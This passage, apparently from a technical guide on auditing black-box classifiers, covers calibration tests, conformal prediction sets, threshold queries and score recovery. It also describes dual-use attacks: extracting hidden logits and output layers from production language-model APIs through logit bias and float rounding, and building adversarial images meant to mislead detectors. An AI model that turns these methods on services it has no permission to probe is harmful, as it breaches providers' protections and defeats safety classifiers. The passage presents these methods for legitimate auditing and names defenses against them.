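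The auditor can test full calibration by comparing ranks. In a fully calibrated classifier, each label's probability matches how often it is right. The first label never has a lower probability than the second, so over many images the second can't be right more often than the first. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 images the first label is right 300 times and the second 380 times. If the classifier were fully calibrated, the second label would be right in at most about half of these 680 cases, or 340. A count of 380 or more would happen only about 0.1% of the time, so the auditor can reject full calibration. The provider could also raise accuracy from 30% to about 38% by swapping the first two labels.

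This test can't reject confidence calibration. A classifier might always give its first label a probability of 0.30 and have that label be right 30% of the time. Its ECE is then 0, even if it gives its second label 0.25 and that label is right 38% of the time, because ECE doesn't use the second label's probability.

The same comparison works within any group defined by the classifier's reply, such as all images whose list begins "beagle, English foxhound". The classifier might put those two labels in the wrong order even if its first label is right more often than its second overall. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 possible ordered pairs, so an auditor who searches them all will find some reversals by chance. The auditor should pick the pairs in advance or require much stronger evidence for each one.

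Low accuracy can also show that a classifier is miscalibrated. A two-class classifier always gives its chosen label a probability of at least 0.5. If it is right only 40% of the time in some group, its average confidence there is at least 0.10 too high, so the ECE for that group is at least 0.10. With 200 examples in the group, the margin of error is about 7 points, and even the upper end of that range, about 47%, is below 50%.

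The overall ECE can still be below 0.10. Suppose the classifier always assigns a confidence of 0.60 and is right 40% of the time in one group and 80% in another of the same size. Its overall accuracy is 60% and its overall ECE is 0, but it is off by 0.20 in both groups. An auditor who cares about groups should therefore measure each one separately.

These accuracy tests catch only extreme failures. With $K$ classes, a classifier's confidence in its top label is at least $1/K$, so a classifier with 1,000 classes fails only if it is right less than 0.1% of the time. Even with two classes, it fails only if it is right less than 50% of the time. IBM's classifier in *Gender Shades* was right for about 65% of darker-skinned women, which is too high to show miscalibration from labels alone.

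### What the top n scores add

If the service returns scores, the auditor can calculate ECE exactly as with the full probability vector, because the formula uses only the top score and whether the top label was right. The auditor can also check each returned label separately. The main difficulty is getting enough examples.

*Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly test data become too sparse for precise estimates. Its method starts from a weak assumption that the classifier is calibrated (worth two examples per bin), then updates its estimate of the accuracy in each bin with the test results. This gives a range of plausible values for ECE instead of a single number. Ji, Logan and colleagues applied it to ResNet-110 with all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, an average of 100 per predicted class, and the estimates for individual classes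 still had wide ranges. The method identified "lizard" as the least accurate class with some confidence but couldn't determine which class was the most accurate.

Ji and colleagues also use these ranges to choose which images to label next. To find the worst-calibrated class, for example, the method concentrates on classes that could plausibly be the worst. In their experiments, this took significantly fewer labels than the baseline methods. It suits an auditor who can query the service cheaply but must pay an expert for each true label.

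The other two measures need probabilities that may be missing. Suppose a service with 1,000 classes returns scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the true label is not in the list. If the scores are true probabilities, the other 995 classes share 0.03, and none can have more than 0.02.

The log loss for this image is at least $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$. It has no upper limit, because the true label's probability could be arbitrarily close to 0. The Brier score is much easier to bound. For one image it equals

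$$1 - 2p_{\text{true}} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2$$

The squares of the five listed scores add up to 0.4129.

- The Brier score is lowest when the true label has 0.02 and the other 994 unlisted classes share the remaining 0.01 evenly. This gives about 1.373.
- It is highest when the true label has almost nothing and two other unlisted classes have 0.02 and 0.01. This gives about 1.413.

The missing scores therefore change the Brier score by at most 0.04. If 5% of the test images have unlisted true labels and similar scores, they add only about 0.002 to the uncertainty in the average. The average log loss has no upper limit with the same images, so an auditor with top-*n* scores should use the Brier score as the main measure and report only a minimum for log loss. When the true label is in the list, the log loss is exact and the Brier score is nearly exact.

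Missing scores also make it harder to test a correction. Mattei and Loureiro show that an auditor with a full probability vector can apply any temperature $T$ without the raw scores, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results. With top-*n* scores, the auditor doesn't know that sum. At $T = 2$, the confidence of 0.60 in the example could fall to anywhere between 0.11 and 0.36, depending on how the 995 unlisted classes share the 0.03. The auditor can instead correct the confidences with histogram binning, an older method that Guo and colleagues also tested. It replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy measured there, which requires only the top score.

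### Prediction sets from ranks alone

Without scores, an auditor can still say how many labels a customer should consider. Conformal prediction is a method for building a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It usually uses the classifier's probabilities, but it also works with ranks:

1. Choose the share of misses to allow, $\alpha$. For 90% coverage, $\alpha = 0.10$.
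2. Send $N$ labeled examples and record the rank of each true label.
3. Sort the ranks from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $r^*$.
4. For each new input, return the first $r^*$ labels.

In Luo and Zhou's example with 1,000 images, the position is $\lceil 1001 \times 0.90 \rceil = 901$. The true label is among the top two for 860 images and the top three for 920, so the 901st smallest rank is 3. The auditor therefore tells customers to consider the top three labels.

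The true label of a new image will then be among those three at least 90% of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000 test images, the rank of its true label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 1,001, so the chance that it is no worse than the 901st of the test ranks is at least $901/1001$, or just over 90%. This holds for any classifier, provided the test images resemble the ones customers will send. The 90% is an average over possible test sets as well as new images.

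These sets are closely related to top-*n* accuracy. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) shows that with unlimited data, $r^*$ is the smallest list length whose accuracy reaches the target. The conformal procedure adds a correction for the limited number of examples.

Because ranks are whole numbers, the sets can cover more than the target. In the example, top-3 sets contain the true label for 92% of the images. Huang and colleagues remove the excess by including the last label at random. Their method would return three labels two-thirds of the time and two otherwise, which averages 2.67 labels and covers 90%. Luo and Zhou's method also returns three labels about two-thirds of the time, but only when the third label's probability is relatively high. It is therefore not purely rank-based, and an auditor who receives no scores can't use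 it.

A short list may not reach the target. For 99% coverage, the auditor needs the rank in position $\lceil 1001 \times 0.99 \rceil = 991$, but the five-label list contains the true label for only 990 images. The auditor knows that $r^*$ is at least 6 but can't see which label is sixth. The only set certain to satisfy the rule contains every class, which is useless to the customer. Five labels would be enough for a target of 98.9%, but lowering the target after seeing the ranks weakens the guarantee, so the auditor should then repeat the test on new images. If the classifier returned only its top label, any target of 60% or more would fail in this example.

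### Whether probabilities make the sets smaller

Dropping the probabilities can make the sets much smaller. Huang and colleagues started with adaptive prediction sets (APS), a standard method that adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the true label and uses the total instead of the rank. They tested seven ImageNet classifiers, using 30,000 images to set the threshold and 20,000 to measure the results. For Inception, one of the seven, APS needed an average of 88.18 labels per set for 90% coverage, while ranks alone needed 6.33. This is probably because the network gives tiny, unreliable probabilities to hundreds of classes, and APS must add many of them to reach the threshold.

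Ranks alone have a drawback, which is that every image gets nearly the same number of labels. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a method called SAPS, which keeps the top probability and uses ranks for everything else. They compared it with APS and with RAPS, a version of APS that penalizes low-ranked labels. The average set sizes over twelve ImageNet classifiers were:

| Method | Uses | 90% coverage | 95% coverage |
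|---|---|---|---|
| APS | All probabilities | 20.95 | 44.67 |
| RAPS | All probabilities, with a penalty for low ranks | 3.29 | 8.57 |
| SAPS | Top probability and ranks | 2.98 | 7.55 |

Most of the improvement over APS comes from reducing the influence of low-ranked classes, which RAPS already does. Keeping the top probability still clearly helps compared with using none. It reduced Inception's average set size to 4.58 labels and let the sets vary from about 3.5 labels for the easiest images to nearly 9 for the hardest. Keeping more probabilities usually didn't help. For another network, ResNeXt101, the average rose from 1.80 labels with one probability to 2.42 with five. An auditor with top-*n* scores therefore has enough information to use SAPS, provided the sets don't have to be longer than the list.

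Luo and Zhou's later comparison is more mixed. They tested their method against APS, RAPS and SAPS on eleven image and text datasets. With a 90% coverage target, their method had the smallest sets on nine of them, but often by a small margin. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its sets averaged 0.90 labels and those from APS averaged 0.92. (An average below 1 means that some sets were empty.) On two of the smallest datasets, its coverage was slightly below 90%, which makes its set sizes there look better than they should.

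The method did worse on the two datasets with the most classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Luo and Zhou | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.68 | 11.94 | 2.45 | 2.18 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 4.08 | 3.26 | 3.98 | 3.42 |

Luo and Zhou attribute this to the spread of the ranks. When the true label is sometimes far down the list, a method that relies mainly on rank has to make the sets larger for every input. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic, APS beat all three methods that give more weight to ranks, so unreliable low probabilities are not always the main problem.

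Neither paper's main comparison includes the simplest alternative, which returns every label whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Luo and Zhou note that this gives the smallest possible sets on average if the probabilities are exactly right. The results therefore show that ranks can beat some common uses of imperfect probabilities, but not that probabilities are unnecessary.

One practical advantage of rank-based sets for an auditor is that their coverage guarantee still holds if the provider changes the temperature without announcing it, because the ranks stay the same. A SAPS threshold would no longer be valid, because the top probability would have changed. Temperature also affects set size. For ResNet-152, Huang and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest ECE also gave the smallest SAPS sets. Mattei and Loureiro cite later work by Dabah and Tirer (2025) on how temperature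 scaling and conformal prediction interact.

### Why coverage is not calibration

A provider cannot use 90% coverage as evidence that its classifier is well calibrated. The two services at 0.80 and 0.99 rank the labels identically, so the auditor would build the same sets for both and measure the same coverage, although one has an ECE of 0 and the other 0.19.

The guarantee would hold even for a classifier that ranked 1,000 classes at random, but the procedure would return about 900 labels each time. The size of the sets shows how useful the classifier is, so the auditor should always report it along with the coverage.

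Coverage is also an average over all inputs. If the sets contain the true label for 97% of the images in a group that makes up three-quarters of the total, and for 69% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%. An auditor who knows the groups in advance can run the procedure separately in each one. Both groups then get at least 90% coverage, and the smaller group's longer lists show customers that the classifier is weaker there.

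An auditor can attach probabilities to the labels of a service that returns none. If "beagle" was right for 840 of the 1,000 test images that got that label, the auditor can tell customers that the label is right about 84% of the time. This figure estimates accuracy, and it would be the same whether the classifier's own confidence was 0.84 or 0.99. To measure that hidden confidence, the auditor needs a different kind of query, such as the threshold queries that Plaud and colleagues use to estimate calibration.

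## Recovering confidence through extra queries

Some services hide their classifier's probabilities but let customers adjust the threshold for choosing one label over another. An auditor can use this control to estimate calibration with one query per labeled example, or to reconstruct the hidden probabilities with several queries per example. Without it, auditors have only weaker methods, some of which measure something other than the classifier's confidence.

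### One threshold question per example

The threshold queries of Plaud and colleagues apply to binary classifiers that give each input a hidden probability $s$ of being positive. The auditor asks at most once per example whether $s$ reaches a chosen threshold $t$, so the audit takes no more queries than an ordinary accuracy test.

A language model with a bias setting can answer the question. The prompt tells the model to reply with A or B, where one letter means "true" and the other "false". If the two tokens have scores $z_+$ and $z_-$, then

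$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_+ - z_-)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge t \iff z_+ - z_- \ge \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The auditor subtracts $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ from the score of the "true" token and reads the label at temperature 0. The label is then "true" only if that token's original probability was at least $t$.

Plaud and colleagues also add 50 to the logits of both tokens, which keeps the model from replying with anything else and doesn't affect the comparison between them. They assign the letters at random for each question because the choice of letter affects the answer. Swapping the letters changed the probability of the same answer by 23 percentage points on average for Mistral 7B and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 4 for Gemma 2 9B. With a fixed assignment, an auditor could confuse the model's preference for the letter A with poor calibration.

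An adjustable minimum score, like the one Clarifai offers, would work the same way on a service that returned tags without scores. The auditor would set the minimum to $t$ and check whether the tag appears.

### Calibration error from single replies

To place an example in a bin such as 0.5 to 0.75, the auditor would have to ask about both edges, which takes two queries. Plaud and colleagues avoid this by splitting the examples at random into $B$ groups, numbered from 0 to $B-1$. Every example in group $b$ gets the threshold $t_b = b/B$. For the bin between $t_{b-1}$ and $t_b$, with midpoint $a_b$, they calculate

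$$\Delta_b = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{group } b-1}\bigl[(y-a_b)\,q\bigr] \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{group } b}\bigl[(y-a_b)\,q\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the example is truly positive, and $q$ is 1 if the reply was yes. The first mean covers examples above the bin's lower edge and the second covers those above its upper edge, so the difference leaves only the examples in the bin. For the last bin, the second mean is 0. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of $\Delta_b$. The bins group examples by the probability of the positive class, from 0 to 1, not by confidence in the top label.

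Suppose an auditor tests a detector of harmful images with two bins and 1,000 images:

- Group 0 has 500 images, of which 230 are harmful. Its threshold is 0, so every answer is yes and the auditor doesn't need to send the queries.
- Group 1 has 500 images and a threshold of 0.5. The answer is yes for 300 of them, of which 180 are harmful.
- For the upper bin, $\Delta_2 = (180 - 0.75 \times 300)/500 = -0.09$.
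- For the lower bin, $\Delta_1 = (230 - 0.25 \times 500)/500 - (180 - 0.25 \times 300)/500 = 0$.

The estimate is 0.09, and the minus sign means that harmful images were rarer in the upper bin (60%) than its midpoint implies (75%). But two bins are too crude, because if all 300 images scored 0.60, the upper bin would be perfectly calibrated.

More bins reduce this problem but leave fewer examples for each threshold. Plaud and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most proportional to $B^3/N + 1/B^2$, provided the true frequency of positives changes smoothly with the score. The best number of bins then grows as $N^{1/5}$, and the mean squared error shrinks as $N^{-2/5}$, compared with $N^{-2/3}$ when scores are visible. If both rates hold exactly, halving the root-mean-square error takes 32 times as many examples with one-bit replies and 8 times as many with scores. Simulations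 of a calibrated classifier roughly matched the slower rate. It is not known whether another one-bit estimator could do better.

The estimate also tends to be positive even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated, because taking the absolute value makes the random noise in every bin positive. A small estimate is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, and four-choice exam questions from MMLU that they turned into 56,168 true-or-false statements. The one-bit estimate typically differed by 0.001 to 0.057 from the ECE calculated with full scores, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.35.

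In a check of the bias mechanism on 4,000 real queries, every reply agreed with the hidden score. The remaining replies were simulated from stored scores to save computing time. The experiments are therefore strong evidence for the statistics but weaker evidence about commercial services, which may change models or settings between queries.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is easier to estimate because the one-bit version has no bias at any sample size. The auditor draws a threshold $T$ at random between 0 and 1 for each example and records:

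- $2(1-T)$ if the example is positive and the reply is no
- $2T$ if the example is negative and the reply is yes
- 0 otherwise

The average of these numbers estimates the Brier score for one class, $(s-y)^2$. Take a positive example with $s = 0.7$, whose true value is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$. With probability 0.7 the threshold is at most 0.7, the reply is yes, and the auditor records 0. With probability 0.3 the threshold is higher and the auditor records a number between 0 and 0.6, which averages 0.3. The expected record is $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. (Counting both classes doubles it to 0.18.)

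A single record is a poor estimate because in this case it is usually 0 and never more than 0.6. The random threshold adds a variance of 0.028 here and at most 1/3 for any example, reaching that maximum when the classifier gives a positive example a probability of 0. With 1,000 examples, the added standard error is at most $\sqrt{1/3000} \approx 0.018$. On all eight combinations of model and dataset, the typical error relative to the full-score result was below 0.007.

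Log loss is much harder to estimate this way. For a positive example, the auditor records $1/T$ when the reply is no, which is very large in the rare cases where $T$ is close to 0. A positive example with $s = 0.01$ has a log loss of 4.6, and the random threshold adds a variance of about 78. The average added variance is at most 1 for a perfectly calibrated classifier, but an auditor who is testing calibration can't assume that the classifier is calibrated.

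Drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1, and weighting the records to compensate, often helps. It cut the typical error for Qwen on BoolQ from about 1.15 to 0.26, but did slightly worse than uniform thresholds for Llama. An error of 0.26 is still large, so the Brier score is the safer measure here too.

### Fitting a temperature from the same replies

Temperature scaling preserves order, so $s$ is above $t$ exactly when the rescaled $s$ is above the rescaled $t$. The auditor can therefore save one reply per example and reuse it to estimate the log loss at every temperature.

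The obvious formula underestimates log loss at high temperatures. As the temperature rises, all probabilities approach 0.5 and the real log loss approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but the estimate from any finite set of replies falls to 0. A fitting program could therefore choose a temperature that is far too high. Plaud and colleagues fix this by estimating the difference between the classifier's loss and the loss from always predicting 0.5, which is $\ln 2$ at every temperature.

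With 1,024 questions for fitting and one query per example, the corrected method achieved an average of more than 98% of the improvement in log loss that temperature scaling gives with full scores. There is no proof that the fitted temperature converges to the best one. If the service has a temperature setting, customers who sample replies can use the fitted value directly.

### More than two classes

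The formula behind the Brier and log-loss estimators doesn't extend in general to more than two classes. The bias setting doesn't provide the right test either, because adding a bias to one of $K$ labels tests whether its score beats the highest of the others, not whether its probability exceeds $t$. Suppose "beagle" has a probability of 0.40. If the next label has 0.35, a bias of −0.14 is enough to displace "beagle", but if the other labels have at most 0.01 each, it takes −3.7.

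Turning a four-choice question into four true-or-false statements, as Plaud and colleagues did with MMLU, avoids the problem but changes what the auditor measures. The four probabilities of "true" don't have to sum to 1, and a model could be well calibrated on the statements but badly calibrated when it picks among four options. The conversion suits tagging services better because they already score each tag separately.

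### Binary search on a logit bias

An auditor can recover the scores by making several queries per example. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the basic method. At temperature 0 the model returns the token with the highest score, so the smallest bias that must be added to another token's score to make the model return it equals the gap between the two scores.

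Suppose "harmful" loses to "harmless", its true probability is 0.20, and the gap is therefore 1.39. The auditor starts with the range from 0 to 8:

| Bias on "harmful" | Winner | Remaining range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | harmful | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | harmful | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | harmless | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | harmful | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | harmless | 1.25 to 1.5 |

After five queries, the probability of "harmful" must be between 0.18 and 0.22. In general, narrowing a range from width $W$ to width $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(W/\varepsilon)$ queries, so going from 100 to 0.1 takes about ten.

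This also works with more than two labels, because the auditor can measure each label's gap to the top label and apply softmax to the results. Ten labels have nine gaps, and measuring them would take about 90 queries per input at ten queries per gap. The probabilities cover only the labels the auditor asked about, so they leave out any chance of a different reply.

Carlini and colleagues use fewer queries by biasing many tokens at once. The returned token's biased score must be at least as high as every other token's, so each reply narrows the possible range of many score differences. In their tests, the best version needed 3.7 queries per score and recovered 18 bits of precision, compared with 10 queries and 7.2 bits for the basic search. They calculate that no method could do much better, because a reply that names one of 300 tokens carries only about 8 bits of information.

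The method works only while the provider offers the bias setting. As a defense, Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. An auditor could still recover a full ranking by blocking each top token in turn, but could not recover the scores.

### Recovery from the top *n* log-probabilities

Fewer queries are enough if the service returns log-probabilities as well, and none beyond the original if the list already contains every candidate label. For missing labels, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, use the top label as a reference:

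1. Send the input without a bias and record the top label's probability, $p_{\text{top}}$.
2. Send it again with a large bias $\beta$ on $n-1$ missing labels, so that they enter the list alongside the top label.
3. Read the new probabilities, $p'_i$ for each added label and $p'_{\text{top}}$ for the reference.
4. Calculate each original probability: $$p_i = p_{\text{top}} \cdot \frac{p'_i}{p'_{\text{top}}} \cdot e^{-\beta}$$

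Adding a bias to a missing label's logit changes the total by which softmax divides, but this total is the same for the missing label and the top label, so it cancels in their ratio. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.62, and a bias of 10 brings the missing label into the list at 0.688 while the top label falls to 0.194. The missing label's original probability is $0.62 \times (0.688/0.194) \times e^{-10} \approx 0.0001$.

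Recovering $K$ probabilities takes about $K/(n-1)$ queries per input, so a classifier with 1,000 labels that returns the top five requires about 250 queries. Another version of the method recovers $n$ labels per query without a reference, but it loses precision when the added labels account for almost all the probability.

Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service sometimes answered the same query differently, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. They identified each copy by the gap between its two highest unbiased log-probabilities, which doesn't change when other tokens are biased. Measuring the gap uses one more place in the returned list, and the auditor has to repeat queries until one copy has answered for every label.

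For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a list of five, they estimate 25,000 calls per input with a stable service and 133,000 with four copies. Their estimate without log-probabilities is 800,000, which seems too low because binary search at the precision they assume takes about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million in total. Few auditors need the whole vocabulary, and the number of queries falls in proportion to the number of labels.

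Providers have restricted this route. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, which also recovers a model's output layer, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the top log-probabilities. This makes step 3 fail, but binary search still works because the bias can still change which token the model outputs. An auditor should test the bias and log-probability settings together before planning an audit around them.

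### What rounding reveals

Even a full list of probabilities does not reveal the common offset of the raw scores. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* shows that token choices can reveal this offset when a computer adds biases to the scores and rounds the results. The rounding depends on the size of each result because adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are $2^{-19}$ apart between 16 and 32, and twice as far apart between 32 and 64.

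Take two pairs of scores, 30 and 28, and 29.875 and 27.875. Both have a gap of 2 and therefore give the same probabilities. Now add 2 to the higher score and $4 + 3 \times 2^{-21}$ to the lower one:

- In the first pair, the higher score becomes 32. The lower one becomes slightly more than 32 but rounds down to it, so the scores tie. If the service breaks ties in favor of the original winner, that token wins again.
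- In the second pair, both results are just below 32, where the spacing is finer. The small difference survives the rounding, and the other token wins.

One token choice thus distinguishes two sets of scores that have identical probabilities. The method repeats such tests near a power of two and recovers both scores exactly in at most 52 queries, provided the scores lie in a known range and don't change between queries. An extended version that searched more than one range recovered the scores on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used serving programs, averaging about 118 calls per input. The researchers ran these programs themselves.

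This is an additional leak for a provider, who can close it by subtracting the highest score before adding the bias. The recovered offset doesn't help with calibration because it doesn't affect any probability.

### Repeated samples

If a language model samples its replies, the share of repeated queries that return a label estimates that label's probability. This works only if the temperature is 1 and the service doesn't discard unlikely tokens before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, a label with a probability of 0.80 and only one alternative would appear 94% of the time.

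Estimating a probability by sampling takes many queries. For a probability of 0.80, eight replies give a standard error of 0.14, and a hundred give 0.04. Seven threshold questions narrow the probability to an interval less than 0.01 wide. Small samples also distort ECE. Suppose a model always gives "true" a probability of 0.80 and is perfectly calibrated. With one sample per question, the auditor records a probability of 1 for 80% of the questions and 0 for the rest, and calculates an ECE of 0.32 instead of 0.

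The Brier score doesn't have this problem. With two independent samples per example, the auditor can add up

$$1 - [\text{sample 1 is right}] - [\text{sample 2 is right}] + [\text{the samples agree}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. Two samples agree with probability $\sum_j p_j^2$, and each is right with probability $p_{\text{true}}$, so the average is exactly the Brier score, $1 - 2p_{\text{true}} + \sum_j p_j^2$. This works for any number of classes and needs no bias setting. It fails on a deterministic image classifier, which returns the same label every time.

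*A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups sampling with other consistency methods, some of which compare a model's answers to differently worded prompts. Agreement across wordings measures how stable an answer is. For example, a model could give "true" a probability of 0.60 under every wording and, at temperature 0, reply "true" each time. Agreement would then be 100%, which is a poor estimate of the probability.

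### Stated confidence

An auditor can also ask a language model to write down its confidence as a percentage. This takes one query and works with almost any text interface, but the number is a new piece of generated text and may have little connection to the probability of the answer. In the experiments by Plaud and colleagues, it was often far off. The table gives the typical error of each method's ECE estimate relative to the ECE from full scores:

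| Model and dataset | ECE from scores | One threshold query | Stated confidence | One sample | Eight samples | Binary search, four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Qwen, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
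| Gemma, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Among the one-query methods, the threshold question was the most accurate in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions involve Qwen, whose probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so even a single sample is usually close to the truth. Binary search with eight queries had an error of at most 0.002 in every case.

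Xie and colleagues describe refinements such as asking the model multiple-choice questions about its certainty, combining its stated confidence with sampling, and using a second model to predict when the first is right. These aim to give users a number that matches how often the answer is correct. An auditor who gets well-calibrated numbers this way learns that the procedure works, but not whether the model's own probabilities are calibrated. If the product shows stated confidence to customers, though, the auditor should test those numbers directly, since people will rely on them.

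### Distance to the decision boundary

An auditor can measure how far an image is from the decision boundary, where the label changes, even when the classifier returns only a top-1 label, with no text or random sampling. To find a point on the boundary, the auditor blends the image with one that has a different label and halves the interval between them with each query. Finding the nearest boundary point takes a longer search.

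In logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, distance has an exact relation to confidence. The model multiplies the input $x$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $c$, and calculates

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + c)}}$$

The label changes where $w \cdot x + c = 0$. The distance from $x$ to this boundary is

$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + c|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The confidence in the chosen label is therefore

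$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lVert w \rVert d}}$$

Confidence rises with distance from the decision boundary, so the auditor can rank the inputs by confidence using labels alone. That ranking is enough to test whether an abstention rule would refer the right cases to a person.

The scale of $w$ remains unknown. At a distance of 2, the confidence is 0.73 if $\lVert w \rVert = 0.5$ and 0.98 if $\lVert w \rVert = 2$. Multiplying $w$ and $c$ by 4, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by 4, turns the first model into the second without moving the boundary, so both models return the same label for every possible input. Distance therefore can't establish calibration even in this ideal case. A single known probability would be enough to find the scale. If the provider disclosed a confidence of 0.88 for an input at a distance of 2, the auditor could calculate that $\lVert w \rVert$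 is about 1 and then calculate the confidence for other inputs from their distances.

In a neural network, even the order of confidences inferred from boundary distance is uncertain, because scores can change faster around some images than others. If the score gap grows by 1 per unit of distance near one image and by 4 near another, the first has a confidence of 0.95 at a distance of 3, while the second has 0.98 at a distance of 1. Membership tests use boundary distance as a stand-in for confidence, so they have the same weakness.

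With enough labeled examples, the auditor can measure how accuracy rises with distance and give customers a useful probability for each label. Like accuracy by label, this probability doesn't measure the classifier's own confidence.

### Choosing a method

| What the service allows | Method | Queries per example | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes and an adjustable threshold or bias | One threshold question | 1 | Calibration of the model's own probabilities, averaged over examples |
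| The same, with a larger budget | Binary search | About 7 to 10 | The model's own probability for each example |
| Several one-token labels and a bias | Binary search on each label | About 4 to 10 per label | The model's own probabilities among those labels |
| Log-probabilities that respond to the bias | Ratio to the top label | About $K/(n-1)$ | The model's own probabilities |
| Random sampling at temperature 1, no bias | Two samples for the Brier score, 100 or more for individual probabilities | 2 to 100 or more | The model's own probabilities |
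| Text replies, but neither a bias nor random sampling | Stated confidence | 1 | The number the model writes |
| A fixed top-1 label | Boundary distance | Tens or more | At best, the order of inputs |

For the last two rows, the auditor should report the calibration of the model's own probabilities as unmeasured, apart from the extreme failures that labels can reveal.

When an auditor can use either single threshold questions or binary search, the choice depends on whether queries or labeled examples cost more. For a calibrated model that always gives "true" a probability of 0.70, an auditor asking one threshold question per example needs about 3.5 times as many examples to estimate the Brier score as precisely as with full scores. Recovering the scores by binary search would take seven to ten queries per example, so the single questions use fewer queries overall. If an expert has to label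 every example, as with medical scans, repeated queries on a small set are usually cheaper. For calibration error, Plaud and colleagues leave open whether extra queries should go to new examples or to more thresholds on the same ones.

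## Testing with adversarial inputs

A top-1 label is enough to confirm an adversarial example but gives little help in finding one. Scores show whether a search is getting closer to an adversarial example, so an auditor without them needs another way to measure progress.

### What the test estimates

The auditor first has to define how large an alteration counts as slight. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and most papers use one of two limits:

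- An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 means that no pixel value may change by more than 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.
- An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a limit of 12.3 allows a typical change of 0.032 to every value, or much larger changes to a small patch.

The auditor also has to choose between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a particular wrong label, such as "harmless" for a harmful image.

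The quantity of interest is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed alteration:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,[\text{the label is correct for every allowed version of image } i]$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. A single adversarial example proves that the bracket is 0 for that image, while a failed search leaves the question open. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 60 of those 80. Its robust accuracy on these images is at most 20%, and it could be 0. (Proving that it is above some level takes a different method, such as counting labels over noisy copies.)

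The upper bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 200 images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. With 5,000 queries per image, the well-known attack HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of the images, while four others succeeded on all of them. An auditor who ran only HopSkipJump would have reported a robust accuracy of at most 79%, when it was actually 0 on those images.

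### Searching with scores

Ilyas and colleagues designed one attack for each of three reply formats. The version for a full probability vector estimates which small changes would raise the probability of the target class fastest:

1. Make $m = 50$ noisy copies of the image in pairs, where one copy adds a random pattern and the other subtracts it.
2. Send all the copies and record the target class's probability for each.
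3. Multiply each pattern by the difference between its two probabilities, and add up the results. The sum is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the probability rises fastest.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in that direction, pull back any value that exceeds the limit, and repeat.

Suppose the target is "tabby cat" and the image shows a beagle. If adding a pattern gives "tabby cat" a probability of 0.012 and subtracting it gives 0.008, the pattern gets a weight of 0.004. An auditor who saw only the top-1 label would get "beagle" both times, and the weight would be 0.

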